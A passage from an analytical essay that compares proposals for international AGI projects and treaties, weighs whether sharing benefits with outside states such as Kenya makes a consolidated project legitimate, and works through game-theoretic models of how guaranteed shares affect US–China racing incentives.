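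China would get reassurance instead of benefits. Belfield thinks bringing adversaries into the project would carry an unacceptable risk of theft. The partnership could still show China edited versions of its risk assessments and test results, tell it about large training runs in advance, and perhaps admit inspectors. This might calm Chinese fears of a surprise attack, but it would not make up for the chips China couldn't buy.

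### Deals that start with the United States and China

China would be a member under proposals that begin with an agreement between it and the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one such agreement, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both countries would stop frontier development. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval, and none could exceed 10²⁴. That cap is a thousand times lower than Forethought's and would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

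This plan has no project, so it has no profits to share. States that joined might get security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls and possibly sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt any attempt they made to build superintelligence.

The pressure on non-members is strong because one holdout could undo the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States and China paused together, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, compares the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

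Kenya would give up more and receive less money under this agreement than under Forethought's draft, but in exchange the leading powers would stop too. A government that mainly fears what a superintelligent project could do to it might value that more than $611 million a year.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council's members can change the terms, and other nations are expected to join later. Scher and colleagues would consider adding powerful states and states with specific leverage over AI development to the council. The Netherlands could make a good case for a seat on those grounds, but Kenya could not.

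*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a deal called Plan A, which would slow AI development instead of stopping it. The United States and China would inspect each other's data centres and together raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, so that superintelligence arrived in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a deal "between all major world powers", with companies in several countries developing AI in parallel. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, opposes a monopoly on AI, so Plan A is an alternative to a consolidated project, but most states are still outside its core bargain.

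Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the terms for other countries. They would agree to follow the rules and would receive data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI-generated wealth. They would be observers with something short of a real vote. Alexander calls the offer a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. The scenario's citizens' dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, but the account gives no figure for the observers' share.

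In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the United States builds some of its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds some in Canada. The idea is that if the deal between them collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new computing power without starting a world war. Mongolia would get investment, but it would also host data centres that China had planned in advance to attack if the deal failed.

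Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands as a side issue, even though they have leverage and would bargain over technology, exemptions and security guarantees. This seems right, and Alexander's phrase "nice gesture" therefore seems to seriously understate what these countries would demand. However, 80,000 Hours reports that the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. That would include the countries Friedman has in mind, but Kenya would remain an observer.

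Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, finds that Plan A details how each side could watch and destroy the other's computing power but gives no procedures for making decisions. An observer can't judge what a partial vote is worth without knowing what the full voters will decide and how. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it or something like it will happen.

### How the offers compare

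The table sets out what each proposal would mean for a state that is outside the project or the core group.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who qualifies | What they give up | What they get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Founders and later investors | States in good standing | Training above 10²⁷ operations, attacks on members | Profit share, paid API access, trade, promises | Founders, mainly the US |
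| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | Humanity in general | Nothing | Gifts from very large profits | Largely open |
| Open global investment | Investors | Anyone who can buy shares | Nothing, for basic shares | Dividends and some votes | Shareholders and the host government |
| Chips for Peace | Coalition members | States that accept the rules | Unregulated frontier development | Benefits of unstated size | The coalition |
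| Allied partnership | US, allies and companies | Participants only | Access to the newest chips, eventually | Nothing from the project | The US |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Not specified | States that join | Training above 10²⁴ operations, unmonitored chip clusters | Security and AI infrastructure | The US and China |
| Plan A | Not specified | States that follow the rules | Unmonitored development | Data centres, AI access, a share of wealth | The US and China |

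Only Intelsat for AGI offers Kenya's finance ministry a fixed percentage in return for restraint, and even under that proposal the United States could probably vote to reinvest the money. Only the last two proposals give China meaningful influence over decisions, and both would require the United States to give up much of the freedom that its lead now gives it. The Netherlands has little reason to accept any proposal's terms for non-members, because Forethought's proposal would make it a founder and Belfield's would make it a partner.

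## Whether sharing benefits makes a consolidated project legitimate

Under Forethought's draft, Kenya might receive more than $600 million a year from a project in which it had little or no vote. Whether this money would make the project legitimate depends partly on what "legitimate" means. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right.

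A project could have public acceptance without a right to rule, or the reverse. It might win over most Kenyans with generous payments and still have no right to decide what they may build. If its AI systems were very persuasive, it could use them to manufacture acceptance, so its popularity would be weak evidence of a right to rule. Acceptance still matters in practice, because institutions work badly when people resist their rules.

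Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund. They argue that an institution can have a right to rule without being fully just, since people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make progress towards it. Under their standard, the institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, do better than the feasible alternatives, and live up to its own stated goals and procedures. It must also give outsiders enough information to judge it and let them challenge whom it answers to and for what.

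This standard is, if anything, too lenient for a consolidated AI project. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that the first AGI project could take over the world, whereas the WTO has no army and cannot do so.

### The argument from compensation

The simplest case for thinking that a guaranteed share makes a project legitimate treats the share as compensation:

1. The project imposes risks on everyone.
2. It asks other states to give up a technology they could pursue.
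3. The project owes compensation to those who bear these costs.
4. A guaranteed share of the benefits is adequate compensation.
5. A project that gives such a share is therefore legitimate, and one that does not is illegitimate.

How the project affects risk depends on what would happen without it. If the alternative is a reckless race between companies, the project might make an AI disaster less likely, which would make Kenyans safer. But it would also increase the danger that a single board ends up dictating to everyone else. Kenyans are more exposed to that danger than Americans, who can at least vote for one of the governments in charge. So the project imposes a risk on outsiders, even if it lowers the total risk.

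The claim about giving up a technology fits China much better than Kenya, which can't build frontier AI. If payments were proportional to what each country gave up, nearly all the money would go to China, yet Forethought's formula gives Kenya about ten times as much as China relative to output. Kenya's more immediate loss would be the right to buy frontier chips.

States outside a consolidated project have a plausible claim to compensation because the project's members would keep building the very thing they forbid others to build. If the ban covered everybody, as MIRI's would, one could fairly object that nobody deserves payment for refraining from something dangerous, just as a drunk driver can't demand compensation for handing over the car keys.

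Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which builds it.) They mention imposed risk only briefly, as a further reason why payment might be due. Their five main arguments don't depend on the project harming anyone:

- Technology can secure basic rights, such as the right to health.
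- Sharing it does enormous good at a relatively small cost.
- Where a person is born is a matter of luck, and it is unfair that so much depends on it.
- AI builds on knowledge that people all over the world have contributed to.
- The rules of the world economy are already unjust, and technology is a powerful way to make up for that.

If any of these arguments works, Kenyans have a claim to a share before they have given anything up. This makes compensation more expensive, because money they are already owed can't also count as compensation. If Kenyans were already entitled to $500 million a year, only $111 million of their $611 million would compensate them for risk and restraint. The good-standing rule also becomes harder to defend, because citizens presumably keep their claim to benefit when their government attacks a member state, but Forethought's draft would cut them off.

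Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution must do something just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh come close to this when they argue that responsibility can pass to whoever is most able to help. Their argument from shared knowledge is less open to this objection, because AI developers turn other people's work into profit. A claim to compensation for risk isn't duty dumping, because the project itself would create the risk.

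### Whether the share is large enough

Suppose the project adds a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. In Kenya, which has 57 million people, this amounts to 570,000 expected deaths. Ten years of payments to Kenya would total about $6.1 billion, or $10,700 per expected death. American government agencies typically value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Scaled down to Kenyan incomes, which are roughly a fortieth of American ones, that figure is still at least $250,000.

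The 1 percent is only an illustration, and Kenyans would also gain from new medicines and cheaper goods. The project would owe them no compensation for added risk if it lowered the overall risk of catastrophe. But if the added risk were real, $11 per person per year would cover little of the compensation owed. And Kenyans may not accept any amount of money for some losses, such as permanent subjection to a foreign board.

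Courts usually don't let a factory decide what it owes its neighbours, but in Forethought's draft the founders choose the 10 percent themselves and can change it if they all agree. The founders have about 9 percent of the world's people and take 67 percent of the equity. They would pay for their shares, which justifies some of the difference but doesn't make them fair judges of what others should get.

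Philosophy doesn't settle how much each person should receive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone is due something significant and that some people may deserve more than others. This rules out giving anyone nothing, but leaves a huge range of possible shares. They also say that a benefit must be something a person is in a position to enjoy. By that standard, the right to buy API access is not a benefit to anyone who is offline.

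The project would claim a right to tell outsiders what they may build, and even an adequate payment would not give it that right. A factory that compensates its neighbours for smoke has settled a debt, but it has no say over what they build. Buchanan and Keohane point out that an institution can serve people's interests without having any right to rule them. The first four premises therefore show, at most, that a project wrongs outsiders if it shares nothing with them.

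### Whether taking the money counts as consent

Buchanan and Keohane note that consent legitimates an institution only if it is substantially voluntary, and that a weak democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO when staying out would hurt it so much. Refusing Forethought's terms could hurt a state even more, because the members would exclude it from all AI-related trade. If Kenya accepted the deal, the members could say that Kenya had agreed to the project's rules, but its consent might not be voluntary enough to make the project legitimate.

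Forethought's summary says states get good standing by agreeing not to train frontier models. The treaty text bases good standing only on how a state has behaved and doesn't mention agreement. Kenya would probably qualify on the first day without signing anything, so its apparent consent might only reflect a lack of chips.

A defender could reply that a state can consent to a hard bargain, just as someone who takes a dull job because the rent is due has consented to it. This seems right, but it matters whether refusing leaves a state worse off than if the project had never existed. If the project invents a cancer drug and won't sell it to Kenya, Kenya has lost nothing it would otherwise have had, though it may still have a moral claim to the drug. But the project is making a threat if it stops Nvidia from selling Kenya chips that Kenya can buy today. Offering to lift such a ban is the false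 "benefit" that Dennis and colleagues warn about. The threat would also grow over time, as more of Kenya's ordinary commerce came to count as AI-related trade.

Lack of free consent doesn't by itself make the project illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that every state must agree, because this would give tyrannies a veto. They add that powerful states usually threaten weak ones more when acting outside institutions than within them. But a project that relies on pressure needs a basis for its right to rule other than the signatures of participating states.

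### Money or a vote

All nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are democracies, so the project would answer to hundreds of millions of voters, but not to people in outside countries such as Kenya. Buchanan and Keohane argue that democracies tend to neglect foreigners' interests, and that making an institution accountable to rich democracies can harm the world's poorest people. They describe the World Bank as highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

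Suppose Kenya could choose between two projects. The first would pay it $6 billion a year, which is about 5 percent of Kenya's output and ten times what it would get under Forethought's formula, but would give outside states no votes. The second would pay it $60 million a year, or about a dollar per Kenyan, but outside states would together hold 40 percent of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so outside states could block one if most of them voted together.

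Kenya's government would have good reasons to take the $6 billion. The money could pay for many hospitals and power stations, and a single small state would rarely cast the deciding vote. The money would probably be the better choice if the project made only ordinary business decisions about prices and products. But if the project were deciding whether to deploy a superintelligence, being able to say no might be worth far more than 5 percent of output.

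Outsiders in the stingy project could also use their votes to get more money, by refusing to approve a deployment until the payments rose. Outsiders in the generous project would have no comparable way to gain votes, and if the board cut their payments they could only complain. This assumes that the board would respect a lost vote, which is doubtful if its members control the servers.

On Buchanan and Keohane's account, the stingy project has the better claim to a right to rule, because the people affected can challenge its terms. But a dollar a year falls well short of the material benefit Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have in mind. They treat the claim to benefit and the right to a say in governance as separate, and think people probably have both. Dennis and colleagues similarly observe that sharing money may do nothing for self-determination or participation. Each project therefore fails people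 in a different way, but only the stingy one gives them a way to fix the problem.

### Dependence on the giver

Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own values and needs, without undue outside control. Sharing benefits can reduce this capacity. A recipient might have to use only the provider's cloud services, or agree not to build competing models. If the provider breaks its promise, the recipient could be more vulnerable than if it had never been promised anything, because it will have planned around the benefits.

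*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) raises the same worry about a $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. The partnership offers grants, credits for using Anthropic's models and technical support to health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The paper suggests that independent evaluation, and open testing tools that work with any company's models, could keep the partnership from creating a new layer of dependence. It also describes how accountability can be lost when one country holds a model's documentation, another hosts its training and the children it affects live in a third, because everyone involved can truthfully say that the responsibility lies elsewhere.

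Hosting the model locally may not make a state independent. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that AI companies sell "sovereignty-as-a-service", such as national clouds and national language models, which can disguise continued dependence on the United States.

The natural reply is that most countries already depend on foreign AI. Third World Network cites a RAND analysis in which American language models received about 93 percent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6 percent. Being ignored could also be worse than being dependent. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI companies and markets bypass much of the Global South rather than exploit it. People there keep working in informal economies increasingly cut off from AI-run credit, insurance and logistics.

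These are good reasons for Kenya to want foreign AI, but weaker reasons for it to accept a single supplier. Today it can switch from an American model to a Chinese one if the terms get worse. A successful project would remove that choice at the frontier, and Kenya's promise not to build its own AI would remove another. Cash and power stations create much less dependence than an API that runs the country's clinics, so the objection counts against particular offers more than against sharing in general.

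### What low- and middle-income countries ask for

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Developing countries' statements there and at other UN meetings that year concern today's AI market, but they are the best available evidence of how these countries might react to a consolidated project.

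Developing countries want a say in how AI is governed as well as a share of its benefits. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for an inclusive framework that makes benefits easier to share. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, warns that these countries could become more dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data. It also insists that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone", which is roughly how decisions would be made in Forethought's project.

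Some requests are much more modest. In April, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the UN that includes Kenya, asked for help with attending the Dialogue, including travel support (G77, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026). An invitation is of little use to a country that can't afford to travel. In September, the bloc's foreign ministers reaffirmed the equality of states and called for a fairer international economic order (G77, *Ministerial Declaration*, 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported that developing nations wanted a greater role in shaping the rules (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

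China presents itself as an ally on digital sovereignty. Its representative in Geneva, Jia Guide, said this means being free to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides (Xinhua, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 2026). China sells AI products, so it has an interest in saying this, but the principle still directly challenges a project that would make trade conditional on good standing.

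Civil society groups make demands similar to those of governments. This matters because governments don't always speak for their people, and some that demand sovereignty abroad allow little freedom at home. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) calls for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes reliance on systems designed for other places as a form of technological colonialism, and asks how the countries affected could gain more influence over AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij question the word "sharing" because it may reflect dependence, and argue that talk of "benefits" hides how much of the profit was extracted from the countries meant to receive them.

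*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists recommendations from an Oxford workshop of experts from rich and poor countries. One is to provide datasets, models and APIs as public infrastructure, as India did with its digital payments system. Countries that want to build things themselves would much prefer this to money, but a project protecting its monopoly could offer only part of it.

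A project that paid well but gave outsiders no say would therefore probably struggle to gain acceptance, at least at first. Some governments might object less once the money arrived.

### The feasibility reply

Forethought ranks its plan as less legitimate than a project led by the UN. It defends the plan by arguing that a UN-led project is less feasible and could get stuck in the Security Council. The realistic alternative may be a project run by the United States alone, which would be less legitimate and less likely to promise other countries anything.

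Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a companion note, adds that global democratic control would require the United States to give up a lot of power, so pushing hard for it could persuade the country to proceed alone. It also argues that including everyone would bring less benefit than it seems. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.

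Comparing orders of magnitude is a reasonable way to estimate how many moral outlooks will shape the future, but a poor way to judge what people are entitled to. Taking the vote away from nine-tenths of Americans would also shrink the electorate by only one order of magnitude, and nobody would call that a small loss.

The note's other evidence is a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by the military or by a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 percent did. This is a reason to worry about giving authoritarian governments formal power. It is a weaker reason to exclude Kenya's government, and we can infer little from it about how people would want their representatives to vote on deploying an AI system.

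Buchanan and Keohane accept a version of the feasibility reply. They would tolerate serious defects in an institution if there were no feasible alternative and the situation without it were bad enough, but only if the institution had the resources and political will to correct those defects. Defects in Forethought's interim treaty could be corrected when permanent terms replace it, but the draft gives outsiders no role in writing those terms.

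The strength of this reply also depends on who is making it. If global control is infeasible mainly because the United States would refuse it, the United States can't use that fact to justify itself. Kenya and the Netherlands didn't create the constraint, so they can reasonably support the project as the best deal on offer.

Finally, a project has to look better than the other alternatives too, not just solo American control. Governments could regulate competing companies, Bostrom's plan would let investors worldwide buy shares, and MIRI would halt development everywhere.

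### Necessary, sufficient, both or neither

| View | Is sharing benefits necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation argument | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone has a claim to benefit | Yes, as a matter of justice | No, because a say is a separate matter |
| Buchanan and Keohane's standard | Not in general, but a project must keep its promises | No, because outsiders must be able to challenge it |
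| Free consent | No, because a state could agree without payment | No, because payment doesn't make agreement free |
| Self-determination | Probably, where states lack the means to build their own AI | No, and some benefits make things worse |
| Feasibility | No, because a project without it might still be the best option | No, because a better option might be feasible |
| Acceptance by those affected | Probably | Probably not |

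Only the compensation argument implies that sharing benefits is enough to make the project legitimate, and it does so by assuming that paying what it owes gives the project a right to rule. The case that sharing is necessary is much stronger. Forethought says that its project would develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity". By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an institution loses much of its claim to legitimacy if it announces such a goal and persistently fails to pursue it. This project would therefore have to share benefits to be legitimate, even if sharing isn't a requirement in general.

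A project that shared its profits but gave outsiders no way to challenge its decisions would be better than one that shared nothing, but it would still lack a convincing right to rule them. Full voting rights for every state may not be achievable. The founders could still make some improvements while giving up very little, such as publishing the accounts behind each payment and giving Kenya a hearing before anyone could strip it of good standing.

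## How a guaranteed share changes the incentive to race

A state such as China races partly to get the benefits of winning and partly to avoid the consequences of losing. A guaranteed share of the benefits makes losing less bad, so it should weaken the incentive to race. Whether China should trust the project to deliver that share is a separate problem. Even if it does, formal models of the race suggest that, to work, the share would have to be far larger than any existing offer and go to states that could win.

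### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how large the share would have to be. Two equally capable states are close to having AGI, and each has to decide whether to deploy it or let the other go first. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The decision depends on five quantities:

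- V is the total value of AGI if it works safely.
- S is the prize share, the fraction of V that goes to the follower.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe (not the number 3.14). It rises as developers spend longer on safety research.
- D is the damage that each state suffers if the AGI is unsafe.
- I is what the leader spends on deployment.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

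Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, because a misaligned AGI would ruin both states regardless of which one built it. To decide whether to go first, a state subtracts the follower's payoff from the leader's. The damage cancels out, leaving (1 − 2S)πV − I. The state does better by going first whenever V is above the racing threshold:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

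The guaranteed share narrows the gap between winning and losing by 2S, because it takes S from the winner and gives S to the loser. The damage from a catastrophe, D, doesn't affect how long either state waits, because in this model, if one state holds back, the other causes the catastrophe anyway.

A planner who cared about both states would add their payoffs together. S would then cancel out, since it only moves value from one state to the other, but the damage would count twice. The planner would deploy only if V was above the social threshold:

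V_social = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

Suppose that I = 1, D = 10 and π = 0.9, and that the follower gets nothing. The states start racing when V reaches 1.11, but the planner would wait until it reached 3.33. If V is 2, the leader expects to lose 0.2 and the follower expects to lose 1. Neither would lose anything if both held back, but each would rather lose 0.2 by leading than lose 1 by following. Tan calls the range of V in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 1.11 to 2.22.

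### How large the share would have to be

The critical share is the value of S that raises the racing threshold to the social threshold:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With the same numbers, S* is one third.

| Follower's share | States start racing when V reaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 1.85 |
| 33.3% | 3.33 (the social threshold) |
| 40% | 5.56 |
| 50% | Never |

A small share changes the incentive to race very little. Giving the follower 10 percent closes only an eighth of the gap between 1.11 and 3.33. Most of the effect comes from the later percentage points, because each one removes a larger fraction of the leader's remaining advantage.

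A one-third share also eliminates the suicide region. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) reuses Tan's model and shows that the region exists only if D is greater than IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). In this example, that condition fails once S reaches one third.

If the follower gets half or more, leading is never better than following. Each state would then prefer the other to pay for deployment, which could delay even safe and useful AI. Tan thinks it is better to set the share too high than too low, because the world can recover from a delay but maybe not from a catastrophe.

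A D of 10 is very mild for a catastrophe, since it is only ten times the cost of deployment. The critical share rises to 48 percent if D is 100 and 49.8 percent if D is 1,000, but never reaches one half. A worse catastrophe gives the planner more reason to wait but has no effect on the racing states, so it takes a larger share to bring their incentives in line with the planner's. For any severe catastrophe, the two sides would have to split the prize almost equally.

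Better safety research and a penalty for deploying uncertified AGI could each reduce the share needed. If research raises π from 0.9 to 0.99 in the original example, the critical share falls from 33 to 8 percent. For the penalty, Tan suggests that a state should have to put down a large deposit before deploying AGI, and lose it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. Without prize-sharing, the penalty in the model would have to be 2D, or 20 in the example, but a 10 percent share would lower it to 14. Tan accepts that no state could put down twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but even a smaller deposit would help.

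The social threshold leaves out most of the world because the planner adds up the payoffs of only the two racing states. A planner who also counted the damage to Kenya would want the racing states to wait longer. The share needed would rise but stay below one half.

### A share for the rival, not for 190 states

S is only the share that goes to the other racing state, so the existing offers are much smaller than they first appear. China's part of Forethought's 10 percent, for example, is only about 0.9 percent of the profits. Setting S to 0.009 in Tan's formula raises the racing threshold from 1.11 to 1.13. Even if the project gave away all its profits and divided them the same way, China would get only about 9 percent.

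Paying Kenya doesn't make losing the race any less bad for China. Such payments could weaken the race by reducing what the winner keeps, but this would affect China only if it had promised to make the same payments if it won. Tan proposes sharing the prize through a windfall clause, but O'Keefe and colleagues' version isn't aimed at the runner-up.

Tan's model also has only two racing states. Extending it to three equal rivals, and counting the damage to all of them, reduces each loser's share to a quarter. But there are now two losers, so the winner keeps only half. Each additional state that could plausibly win reduces the winner's share further.

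### When the two sides are not equal

In Tan's model, the states are equally capable, and whichever one wins pays the other. A consolidated project would instead offer to pay China if the project won, provided that China did not race. China would not promise to pay anything if it won.

Tan's payoffs can still give a rough price for this offer, although the calculation isn't in the paper. Let p be China's chance of winning if it races, and suppose that it pays the deployment cost only if it wins. The expected damage cancels out as before. Racing is then worth p(πV − I) to China, and staying out is worth SπV, so China does better by staying out if:

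S ≥ p(1 − I/(πV))

When AGI is worth far more than it costs to deploy, the right-hand side is close to p, so China needs a share of the prize roughly equal to its chance of winning all of it. If it has a 20 percent chance of winning, it needs about 20 percent of the prize. Forethought's 0.9 percent would be enough only if China put its chances at around 1 percent, which seems far too low for a country about six months behind the frontier. A cautious government might accept somewhat less in return for certainty.

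As the American lead grew, China would accept a smaller guaranteed share in exchange for not racing, because its chance of winning would fall. Unfortunately, the United States would also have less reason to offer a share.

Each state may also trust its own safety work more than its rival's. Tan points out that this gives it an extra reason to go first, which gets stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. Suppose each state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8. With D at 10 and I at 1, the expected damage avoided by going first equals the cost of deployment, so each state races however little AGI is worth. Guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize changes nothing in this version until that share exceeds 53 percent. A minor AI disaster could then speed up the race by making each state more anxious to keep AGI out of the other's hands.

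Money is a poor remedy for this problem. Joint testing might help more if it showed American and Chinese officials that their safety standards were similar.

### Losing to an enemy

Tan treats the prize as something states can divide like money, but only one side can have military superiority. Suppose half the value of AGI comes from profit, which states can share, and half from power that only the winner can have. Giving the loser a third of the whole prize would then take two-thirds of the profit.

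Losing can also be worse than getting nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much teams mind a rival winning, which it calls enmity (e). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer safety precautions. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper notes that e could be even higher for teams that hate each other, but doesn't model this.

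Lower enmity (e) between teams reduces the risk of disaster whenever that risk is above zero. If two teams know each other's abilities, and those abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67 percent when e is 1 to 42 percent when e is 0.5.

A guaranteed share gives the runner-up less reason to take risks, so the leader can be more careful. The leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by e, which measures how much the teams fear losing, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25, the leader's AI is safe with probability 0.25 if e is 1, and 0.5 if e is 0.5. If e is 0.25, the leader can take every precaution and still win. A US-led project could therefore do more safety work with the same six-month lead if China were less afraid of losing.

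Adding a similar term to Tan's model gives a rough idea of how much enmity raises the price of restraint. Neither paper makes this combination, so it is only an illustration. Suppose the follower loses an extra eπV when its rival wins, where e is now a fraction of the value of AGI. The racing threshold becomes:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S + e)π)

If e is 0.5 and the follower gets nothing, racing starts at 0.74 instead of 1.11. A one-third share, which was previously enough to raise this threshold to the social threshold of 3.33, now raises it only to 1.33. If the social threshold stays fixed, reaching it requires a share of about 0.58. If the planner also counted the follower's extra loss, the social threshold would rise to 6.67 and the required share to two-thirds.

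An American president would be very unlikely to agree to give China 58 percent of the prize after winning the race. The United States might instead try to reduce e. In the formula, cutting e by 0.2 has the same effect on the threshold as giving the follower another tenth of the prize. A believable promise not to attack China or undermine its government could be worth that much to Beijing, and the United States would give up far less by making it. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest building trust, sharing technologies and merging into joint projects, though merging only the American laboratories could raise e for China.

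Governments may also be overestimating what they would gain by winning the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters assume, and that racing makes a state's opponents more likely to race too. If the winner's advantage would be modest, governments that realised this would need less compensation for staying out of the race.

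### Sharing capability can bring a laggard into the race

An offer of compute, model weights or technical help may reduce a lagging state's fear of losing the race, but unlike cash, it may also directly improve that state's chance of winning.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study whether a race over a dangerous technology becomes safer or more dangerous when the laggard catches up. In their model, both sides learn more about the technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy a powerful version that it barely understands, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. A disaster reduces each side's payoff by 1, and losing to the rival reduces a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

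Helping a laggard catch up can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on enmity and on how capable the laggard already is. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits because deploying isn't worth the risk. Help then makes deployment more attractive, which raises the risk of disaster. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys despite the danger while it is behind. Help then lets it compete with a safer version, which lowers the risk.

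Under certain conditions, the model makes this more precise using the product of e and the chance that the laggard's existing technology would end the race, either by winning or by causing a disaster. If this product is at most twice the risk of a cautious deployment, neither side takes any risk. Catching up makes the race more dangerous when the product is between that level and a second, higher threshold, and safer when it is above both.

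China is capable, only about six months behind, and may see an American monopoly as close to a disaster. If it does, then under this model cutting off its chips could leave it in the most dangerous position, with enough capability to gamble and little hope of catching up safely. But if its enmity is only moderate, giving it chips would be a mistake. No one can measure enmity well enough to be confident which case applies. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model to decide whom to help, and suggest that reducing enmity may be better.

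Sharing safety research can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example, with enmity (e) at 0.3, two states at different levels both avoid deploying their most powerful technology if doing so carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If safety research cuts that risk to 16 percent, both deploy it at every stage. Each deployment is safer, but the states deploy often enough that the overall risk rises. This problem shrinks when enmity is high, because the states may already be deploying their most dangerous systems. It disappears if the research makes the technology safe enough.

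A project could avoid some of these problems by sharing something other than AI capability. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This is close to a benefit-sharing guarantee in which China gives up frontier AI and gets new medicines or energy technology. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is within a middle range.

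### Models in which states hold back without payment

Tan's result depends on the assumption that a state can't make the world safer by waiting. Other models drop this assumption, and in some of them fear of a catastrophe is enough to stop the race.

Tan gives a nuclear example of the difference. If neither state strikes first, there is no war, so waiting avoids the damage, which no longer cancels out. With the numbers used earlier, the threshold for acting first would be 2.22 instead of 1.11, even with no prize-sharing, and it would keep rising as the damage grew.

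In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to superintelligence. Two states each either pause or race. There is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and none if it paused. If no catastrophe occurs, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs each state C.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas then imply that a mutual pause can hold if C is more than about 1.6. But unless C is above 8.9, each state would still race if it expected the other to. Between these values, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

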